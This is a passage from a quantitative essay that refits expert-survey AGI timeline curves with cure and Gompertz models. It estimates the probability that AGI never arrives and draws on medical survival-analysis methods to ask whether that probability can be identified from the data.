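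FAOL should have a larger never-mass than HLMI, because only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. With lognormal curves, π is 0.81 for FAOL and 0.91 for HLMI, a ratio of 0.89, so an 11% chance that some disruption permanently prevents full automation would account for the difference. The log-logistic curves also give 11%, but the Weibull curves give only 2% (own calculation). As the earlier division of the two curves showed, even 11% would leave the gap in dates between HLMI and FAOL unexplained.

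### The defective Gompertz curve

The defective Gompertz curve, whose hazard keeps halving at fixed intervals, has the formula

F(t) = 1 − exp(−A(1 − e^(−bt))).

The hazard starts at A × b per year and totals A over all future time, so the curve levels off at 1 − e^(−A), leaving a probability of e^(−A) that AGI never arrives.

With only two unknowns, the curve can match two of the survey's three points, and the 50% and 80% points are the better choice because they lie closest to the plateau. Since −ln(1 − F) equals A(1 − e^(−bt)), dividing the equation for the 50% point by the one for the 80% point removes A. For FAOL this gives

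(1 − e^(−87b)) / (1 − e^(−820b)) = ln 2/ln 5 = 0.431,

which has the solution b = 0.00643, and then A = 1.618. The never-mass is e^(−1.618), or 20%. For HLMI, b = 0.0167 and A = 2.103, so the never-mass is 12% (own calculation). This lies between the log-logistic and Weibull estimates.

The hazard for the HLMI curve starts at 3.5% a year and halves every 42 years. For the FAOL curve, it starts at 1.0% a year and halves every 108 years. Both curves are too high at the 20% point, giving 23.1% by 2031 for HLMI and 23.4% by 2051 for FAOL (own calculation).

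The misses occur because a defective Gompertz hazard falls from the first day, while the hazard in the survey curves stays roughly constant before it falls. The survey hazard for FAOL averages 0.80% a year both up to 2051 and from 2051 to 2110, then drops to 0.13% a year. For HLMI it averages 2.8% up to 2031, 2.9% from then to 2047, and 1.5% from 2047 to 2110 (own calculation). The Gompertz hazard has to start too high to be low enough after the median. A mixture cure model avoids this because G's own hazard can rise or stay constant at first.

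These curves give conditional medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2082 for FAOL, close to those of the cure models despite the poor fit at 20%.

### The same answers, summarised differently

The refit gives very different results for other summaries of the 2023 answers than for the mean curves. Adamczewski's recommended curve, which takes the median respondent and pools the two milestones, reaches 20%, 50% and 80% after 25, 50 and 80 years. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the upper stretch to the lower one is (ln 80 − ln 50)/(ln 50 − ln 25), or 0.68, which is below both 1 and the Weibull curve's 0.74. Lowering π always raises a curve's ratio, so all three shapes fit best with π at 1, and the estimated never-mass is zero. The defective Gompertz curve doesn't fit either, because it has a falling hazard, while the hazard here rises from 0.9% a year to 1.9% and then 3.1% (own calculation).

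So the 18% to 20% probability that FAOL never happens comes from averaging the respondents' curves, and it disappears when the median is used instead, just as Ivan's doubt did earlier. Anyone who quotes a refitted probability of "never" should say which kind of group curve it came from.

The results differ just as sharply between the two question formats. The median answers to the fixed-years HLMI questions were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Each period is double the previous one, so the three points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With π = 0.6, the answers divided by π are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which are symmetric around one half. The lognormal and log-logistic models therefore fit exactly, with a conditional median of 20 years and a never-mass of 40%. The Weibull model gives a never-mass of 49%.

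Respondents who got the fixed-probabilities questions gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Fitted to these medians, the lognormal and log-logistic models assign no probability to "never", and the Weibull model assigns it 2% (own calculation).

The estimated 40% chance that HLMI never arrives depends on how far the fixed-years group's curve has flattened by 40 years, where their last question stopped, so it doesn't show that the group held that view. If their median answer for 40 years had been 60% instead of 50%, the log-logistic curve would have given a 10% chance of never. The group's average answers (18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%) give 1% with a lognormal curve, 10% with a log-logistic one and 32% with a Weibull one (own calculation).

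### If the curve assumes arrival

The fixed-probabilities questions make it plausible that respondents gave answers conditional on HLMI arriving, because someone asked in how many years HLMI will be 90% likely may assume it is coming and think only about the date. If a respondent typed "never" only at 90%, the gamma fit then removes most of their remaining doubt about whether HLMI will arrive. The fixed-years questions ask for the chance that HLMI arrives within a set period, which is an unconditional probability on any ordinary reading.

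The HLMI curve is also conditional in a narrower sense, because its respondents had to assume that no catastrophe would end research. There is less reason to discount the FAOL curve for catastrophes.

On this reading, π can't be estimated from the survey, so the calculation has to assume a value. By the quantile rule, the unconditional median is the date when the published curve reaches 55.6% if π = 0.9, or 62.5% if π = 0.8.

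Both levels lie between the published 50% and 80% points, so the dates require interpolation. On the scale used for Samotsvety's forecast, where a lognormal curve is a straight line, the date for π = 0.9 is a fraction

Φ⁻¹(0.556)/Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.140/0.842 = 0.166

of the way from the 50% point to the 80% point. For π = 0.8, the fraction is 0.379. The new waits are then

HLMI, π = 0.9: 24 × (87/24)^0.166 = 29.7 years, or 2053

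HLMI, π = 0.8: 24 × (87/24)^0.379 = 39.1 years, or 2062

FAOL, π = 0.9: 87 × (820/87)^0.166 = 126 years, or 2149

FAOL, π = 0.8: 87 × (820/87)^0.379 = 203 years, or 2226 (own calculation).

The next table compares the two readings. The figures for 2100 come from the same interpolation, except those in the inclusive rows, which come from the three cure models (own calculation).

| Milestone and reading | Unconditional median | Conditional median | Probability by 2100 | Never-mass |
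|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, as published | 2047 | 2047 | 78% | 0% |
| HLMI, inclusive | 2047 | 2041 to 2044 | 78% to 79% | 8% to 18% |
| HLMI, conditional, π = 0.9 | 2053 | 2047 | 70% | 10% |
| HLMI, conditional, π = 0.8 | 2062 | 2047 | 62% | 20% |
| FAOL, as published | 2110 | 2110 | 46% | 0% |
| FAOL, inclusive | 2110 | 2085 to 2086 | 46% to 47% | 18% to 20% |
| FAOL, conditional, π = 0.9 | 2149 | 2110 | 42% | 10% |
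| FAOL, conditional, π = 0.8 | 2226 | 2110 | 37% | 20% |

With a never-mass of 20%, the FAOL median is 2110 if respondents had already allowed for the possibility of never, and 2226 if they hadn't. The assumption about what respondents allowed for changes the FAOL median more than doubling the never-mass from 10% to 20% does.

### Why a flat curve moves so far

With π = 0.9, total probability reaches 50% when the published curve reaches 55.6%, or 5.6 percentage points past its median. The HLMI curve rises about one point a year after its 2047 median, so this takes nearly six years. The FAOL curve rises about one point every seven years after its 2110 median, so it takes 39 years (own calculation).

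In the interpolation formula, the wait grows by a factor that depends only on π and the ratio of the 80% wait to the 50% wait. That ratio is 3.6 for HLMI and 9.4 for FAOL, but 1.6 for Adamczewski's median curve. Discounting his curve by 10% or 20% moves its 50% date from 2073 to 2077 or 2083, even though it pools answers to both questions (own calculation). The long delays in the FAOL rows are therefore partly a result of averaging a divided group.

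Earlier dates barely move, because the curves are steep there. With π = 0.9, the 20% date moves from 2031 to 2032 for HLMI and from 2051 to 2054 for FAOL. With π = 0.8, those dates become 2033 and 2058. Later dates move much further. With π = 0.9 and the lognormal line extended beyond the last point, the 80% date moves from 2110 to about 2178 for HLMI and from 2843 to after 4200 for FAOL. With π = 0.8, neither curve ever reaches 80% (own calculation). A policymaker interested in a one in five chance of HLMI can almost ignore the distinction between the two readings.

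A flat curve also makes the new date depend heavily on the method used to join the survey points. The next table gives the unconditional medians under three methods. The third uses the lognormal cure model from the inclusive reading, only because it gives a smooth curve through all three points (own calculation).

| Way of joining the points | HLMI, π = 0.9 | HLMI, π = 0.8 | FAOL, π = 0.9 | FAOL, π = 0.8 |
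|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in years | 2059 | 2073 | 2246 | 2415 |
| Lognormal scale | 2053 | 2062 | 2149 | 2226 |
| Smooth curve through all three | 2052 | 2060 | 2131 | 2168 |

The straight line is the least believable method because it makes the FAOL curve slow abruptly at its median, from 0.5 to 0.04 percentage points a year. The lognormal scale has a milder kink there and the smooth curve has none, so the FAOL dates of 2149 and 2226 are probably somewhat too late. HLMI's dates hardly change between the last two methods. Adamczewski has published the code and data, so readers can avoid interpolating by looking up the years in which the full curve reaches 55.6% and 62.5%.

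### When one factor is too simple

Multiplying the whole curve by 0.9 makes sense for an obstacle that exists from the start. A 10% chance that no machine can ever do every human task lowers the probabilities for 2030 and 2100 by the same proportion. A catastrophe, however, prevents HLMI only if it happens before HLMI arrives.

Suppose the published HLMI curve assumes no disruption, and each year carries a constant 0.2% risk of a disruption that permanently ends AI research. The chance of such a disruption over the 87 years to 2110 is 16%. But half of the forecast probability of HLMI falls before 2047, when little of that risk has built up. With straight lines between the published points, the chance of HLMI by 2047 drops only from 50% to 49%, and the median moves to 2049. The chance by 2110 drops from 80% to 76% (own calculation). A flat 16% discount on the whole curve would move the median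 much too far.

The inclusive and conditional readings can also both be partly right. HLMI respondents may have allowed for impossibility in their answers, as the inclusive reading assumes, while following the instruction to ignore disruption. If the chance of impossibility is 9%, as the lognormal fit estimates, and the chance of permanent disruption is a flat 10%, the probability that HLMI never arrives is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09, or about 18%. The unconditional median is then 2052 or 2053, depending on the interpolation (own calculation).

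Another possibility is that the two halves of the sample understood their questions differently. Suppose the fixed-probabilities half took arrival for granted and the fixed-years half gave total probabilities. The published curve gives both halves equal weight and stands at 50% in 2047. If the first half's average for that year is x, the second half's must be 1 − x. Discounting only the first half by 20% gives

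[0.8x + (1 − x)]/2 = 0.5 − 0.1x.

The fixed-probabilities group reaches 50% after 17 years, well before 2047, so x is more than one half. The corrected probability for 2047 therefore lies between 40% and 45% (own calculation). Applying π = 0.9 to everyone gives 45%, so that row of the table slightly understates the correction in this case.

### The newer survey

For the December 2024 round, Portfolio gives 50% dates of 2042 and 2098 but no 20% or 80% dates. A single point can't determine a cure model, so the inclusive refit can't be done until the other percentiles are available.

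The conditional reading depends only on the upper half of the curve, and a rough estimate is possible if the curve's shape hasn't changed since 2023. The new medians, counted from 2024, are 18 years for HLMI and 74 years for FAOL. Stretching them by the same factors as before moves the HLMI median to about 2046 with π = 0.9 and 2053 with π = 0.8, and the FAOL median to about 2131 and 2197, respectively (own calculation).

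The assumption may well be wrong. The wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about five times the wait for a 10% chance in the 2022 survey, and nearly seven times the wait for a 10% chance a year later. If the upper half of the curve has changed by a similar amount since then, the FAOL dates could be off by decades, while the HLMI dates would move by only a few years.

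## Whether the data can tell never from very late

The lognormal refit of the FAOL curve levels off at 81%, which leaves a 19% probability that full automation never arrives. Suppose we move that 19% into a bell curve centred on the year 10,000, with a standard deviation of 500 years. Under the new curve, full automation is certain to arrive eventually, but the curve is practically identical to the old one until after the year 7000. The last published point on the survey curve is in 2843, so both curves fit the published points equally well.

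Some of their summaries differ all the same (own calculation).

| Summary | 19% never | 19% around the year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional median | 2110 | 2110 |
| Conditional median | 2085 | 2110 |
| 90% date | none | about 9970 |
| Mean wait from 2023 | infinite | about 1,600 years |

The conditional medians are 25 years apart because "if full automation arrives" includes very late arrivals in the right-hand column, and the cure model has no very late arrivals.

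An analyst can do the same with any curve that stops at a last date T. Choose a larger probability of arrival, π′, and let G′(t) = (π/π′)G(t) up to T. Then

π′G′(t) = πG(t) for every t up to T,

and G′ can climb the rest of the way to 100% after T, where there are no data. Unless something restricts the shape of G, π can therefore be anything from F(T) to 1. The last published point on both survey curves is at 80%, so in each case the never-mass could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

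### What it takes to estimate a cured share

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty whenever a study ends while some patients are still well. They ask whether the model is identifiable, meaning that only one combination of π and G fits. It usually is if we know the whole curve out to infinity. *Identifiability of cure models revisited* (Hanin and Huang, 2014) gives the conditions, which common shapes such as the lognormal and the Weibull meet. *Identifiability of cure models* (Li, Taylor and Sy, 2001) describes an exception, in which a patient's characteristics can affect the chance of ever having the event in any way but don't affect its timing.

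Each refit gave a single value of π because the formula for G supplied the part of the curve that the survey lacked.

Real studies end, so they also need long enough follow-up, the time during which doctors track patients. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, credit Maller and Zhou with the standard condition, which dates from the early 1990s. The study must outlast the latest time at which an uncured patient could relapse. If it ends sooner, some patients who are still well will relapse later, and an analyst who reads the cured share off the end of the curve will overestimate it. A reader who treats all the residual mass in an AGI forecast as never-mass makes the same mistake.

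*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* applies one of the tests to 261 leukaemia patients. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came 4.6 years into the study, and none occurred in the remaining 980 days of follow-up. There had been 19 in the 980 days up to that last event, and the test requires at least ten. The statisticians therefore concluded that the events had probably stopped and that the plateau formed by the remaining third of patients was real.

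The strict condition assumes a date after which relapse is impossible. Yuen and Musta find this unrealistic, because some cancers occasionally return after 20 years, and they would accept a study that misses less than, say, 1% of the uncured patients' events. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) cites simulations in which following patients for longer than this brought little improvement. The tutorial also describes a check called RECeUS, which divides the share of uncured patients who haven't had the event by the share of all patients who haven't. This ratio should be below 0.05, and for the leukaemia patients it was 0.006.

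The next table applies both checks to the refitted survey curves, with 2110 as the end of follow-up for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL (own calculation).

| Refit | Share of eventual arrivals by the last point | RECeUS ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, lognormal | 88% | 0.59 |
| HLMI, log-logistic | 87% | 0.67 |
| HLMI, Weibull | 98% | 0.10 |
| FAOL, lognormal | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| FAOL, log-logistic | 97.2% | 0.14 |
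| FAOL, Weibull | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

Only the Weibull refit of FAOL passes. This is weak support for it, because the result depends on the shape of G, and the survey data can't be used to choose that shape. With the leukaemia patients, analysts could score each model by how well it fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters. The best model without a cured group scored 610 and the Weibull cure model 589, where lower is better. The gamma and log-logistic cure models scored within two points of the Weibull, so even the patient data gave little evidence about the shape, though they gave strong evidence of a cured group. All three survey refits go exactly through the same three points, so they can't be compared by how well they fit.

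Yuen and Musta's own test doesn't need a formula for G, but the analyst has to name a date after which the event is practically impossible and assume that events only become rarer towards the end. Assuming this rules out a hump around the year 10,000 before anyone looks at the data. The choice of date matters just as much, because if full automation could arrive at any time up to the year 10,000, the last 1% of arrivals might raise the curve by only 0.0001 percentage points a year after 2843 (own calculation), which no survey could detect.

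Statisticians therefore want outside evidence before they fit a cure model. Farewell (1986) asked in the subtitle of *Mixture models in survival analysis* whether such models are "worth the risk". Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite him in warning against indiscriminate use of cure models, and they ask for large samples, long follow-up and good biological evidence that some patients are cured. Their example was tonsil cancer, where radiation can kill every cancer cell and nearly all recurrences happen within a known period.

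Even so, they had to add a rule that everyone who is still well after the last recurrence counts as cured, because their estimates were sometimes unstable without it. The same rule would count the whole 20% at the end of either survey curve as probability that AGI never arrives. Biology supports the rule for tonsil cancer, but nobody knows of a period within which AGI must arrive if it is going to arrive at all.

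A forecast curve also isn't based on observed survivors. The leukaemia plateau consists of 87 people who were well when doctors last saw them, whereas the 1,714 respondents to the HLMI questions all gave opinions about a single future. Surveying more people makes the average opinion more precise, but it doesn't lengthen the follow-up. However, forecasters can say whether "after 2100" means 2150 or never, while patients can't tell their doctors whether they are cured. Researchers can also cover the next thousand years by asking forecasters about the year 3000.

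### From a flat curve to a belief in never

The FAOL curve climbs from 20% to 50% in 59 years, then takes another 733 years to reach 80%. This flattening does not necessarily mean that forecasters think full automation may never arrive.

This follows only if the flattening comes from what people answered. But the fixed-years questions about FAOL stopped at 50 years, and about 85% of the people who gave a date for a 90% chance put it within 500 years. The curve's height in 2843 therefore comes mostly from extending the gamma curves fitted to their answers. The number used for "never" can also produce a plateau. David answered "never" at both 50% and 90%, and his curve is at 16% after 1,000 years. Too few ESPAI respondents answered as he did to affect the average much, but if 7 in 170 had, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, they would have kept the average about 3.5 points below 100% at that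 date (own calculation). Such a plateau reflects real doubt, but the number the analyst chose for "never" determines how long it lasts.

The flattening also has to appear in individual forecasts, not only in their average. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters have constant-hazard curves with a median of 30 years, and the other 20 have curves with a median of 3,000 years. The average reaches 80% after 200 years and only 82% after 400. Anyone who saw only those 400 years would estimate a never-mass of about 18%, although all 100 forecasters are certain that AGI will arrive (own calculation). The FAOL respondents were divided in much this way, and the refitted never-mass disappeared when the median replaced the mean.

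Some of that division may come from the questionnaire. Adamczewski gives the example of automating the job of retail salesperson. The median respondent to the fixed-years questions gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities questions gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date for a 50% chance. Averaging two groups that answer so differently stretches the combined curve, even if their underlying views are the same.

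A forecast curve that flattens implies a chance that AGI never arrives only if the forecaster expects it to stay flat below 100%. The rule of thumb based on the age of AI research and the compute model with slowly growing budgets both produce curves that rise more and more slowly for centuries but still reach 100%.

So the presence or absence of a plateau is weak evidence of whether a forecaster gives some probability to AGI never arriving. Clara gave "never" as the 90% date, yet the curve fitted by least squares passes 99% within 228 years. Comments from the forecasters themselves are much better evidence because they can give reasons that a curve can't show. For example, the two Samotsvety members who left their 90% dates blank explained that a catastrophe might come first.

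### Whether never-mass is worth adding

One objection to cure models is that three answers are too few to justify a third parameter. Emma gave 20 years for a 10% chance of AGI, 60 for 50% and 200 for 90%. The next table shows a lognormal cure model's estimates of the probability that AGI never arrives when only her last answer changes (own calculation).

| Emma's 90% answer | Estimated never-mass |
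|---|---|
| 180 years | 0% |
| 200 years | 3% |
| 250 years | 7% |
| 300 years | 8% |

If Emma was thinking of 180 years and rounded up to 200, her 3% probability that AGI never arrives comes only from the rounding. The model has three unknowns and is fitted to three answers, so it always fits exactly, and the fit would not reveal the mistake.

This is a good reason not to estimate π separately for each respondent. It is a weaker reason to leave π out, because a gamma or lognormal curve then assumes that π is 1, and the three answers don't support that value any better. The objection also doesn't apply to people who said "never" outright, because they already gave the information that the curve is supposed to supply.

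Adding a probability that AGI never arrives hardly changes forecasts for the next decade or two, so another objection is that it makes little difference to the probabilities people care about most. Even if a published curve assumes arrival, a 10% chance that AGI never arrives lowers a 20% chance of arrival by a given date only to 18%, a smaller change than the difference between most pairs of forecasters. The same 10% makes a larger difference to medians and to probabilities for the end of the century. Readers also need an explicit probability of arrival to correct reporting errors, such as taking LEAP's conditional median for an unconditional one.

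The most practical objection is that a very late arrival and no arrival call for the same decisions. In a related argument from 2026, Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date, so people should spread their probability widely and prepare for late arrival as well as early. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

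Ord thinks late dates matter because the world will have changed by then and because slow projects have time to produce results. By 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and mass unemployment. Founding a research field or an organisation takes years but can have an unusually large effect. He estimates that a book needs about five years to make a difference and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so writing a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

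The probability that AGI never arrives has almost no effect on that calculation. If Ord's curve assumed arrival and the true π were 0.9, the one in five would become 18%, and the book would keep 82% of its value (own calculation). The late dates in his argument are mostly ten to thirty years away, and the argument doesn't depend on how the 10% he leaves for after the next 100 years is split between the year 3000 and never. For planning, his case therefore supports the objection about the distant tail, but it also shows how much the decades before it matter.

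The objection is weaker for projects that last a century or more, such as a nuclear waste store or a permanent endowment. On the same assumption about Ord's curve, the chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived after 100 years nearly doubles, from 10% to 19% (own calculation).

Why AGI never arrives can matter more than how likely that outcome is. If AGI arrives in the year 10,000, civilisation will have lasted another 8,000 years. If it never arrives because a catastrophe ended AI research, civilisation may not have survived either, and a planner would want to prevent that catastrophe. A permanent ban is different because governments choose whether to impose one. For practical purposes, "never" is close to a very late date only if AGI turns out to be impossible.

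### Bounds, a range for π or a direct question

An analyst who has only a published curve can still put bounds on the probability of never. If respondents gave total probabilities, it lies between zero and the probability left after the last date asked about, with no assumption needed about late arrivals. The bounds are wide when the questions stop at an early date, as they did for the fixed-years FAOL group. That group's answers alone would allow a probability of never as high as 75.3%.

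The bounds on the conditional median are much tighter. It is the date at which the curve reaches 50% if there is no never-mass, or 40% if all of the last 20% is never-mass. Interpolation on the lognormal scale puts it between 2040 and 2047 for HLMI and between 2085 and 2110 for FAOL (own calculation). The survey therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of when HLMI will arrive, if it does, even if the dispute about never remains unsettled.

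Bounds don't work if respondents took arrival for granted. The analyst can instead show how the results change over a range of probabilities that AGI never arrives, much as Yuen and Musta suggest trying several final dates in their test. But somebody has to choose the range, and readers may treat its midpoint as an estimate. Evidence from another survey makes the choice less arbitrary. Müller and Bostrom's "never" answers implied an average probability of never between 3.8% and 18.4%, and applying that range to the 2023 HLMI curve moves its median from 2047 to between 2049 and 2060 (own calculation). Those respondents answered a decade earlier about a less demanding milestone, so the range is only a starting point.

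Asking for π directly is the best option for new surveys, because it needs no formula and only one extra question. It also lets researchers check each respondent's consistency, since someone who gives an 85% chance of AGI by 2100 can't consistently give "never" more than 15%. The answers would still depend on the wording. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable because it changes so much with the question format, and there is no reason to expect opinions about "never" to be steadier. A survey could measure the effect of wording by asking half its respondents for the chance that AGI ever arrives and the other half for the chance that it never does.
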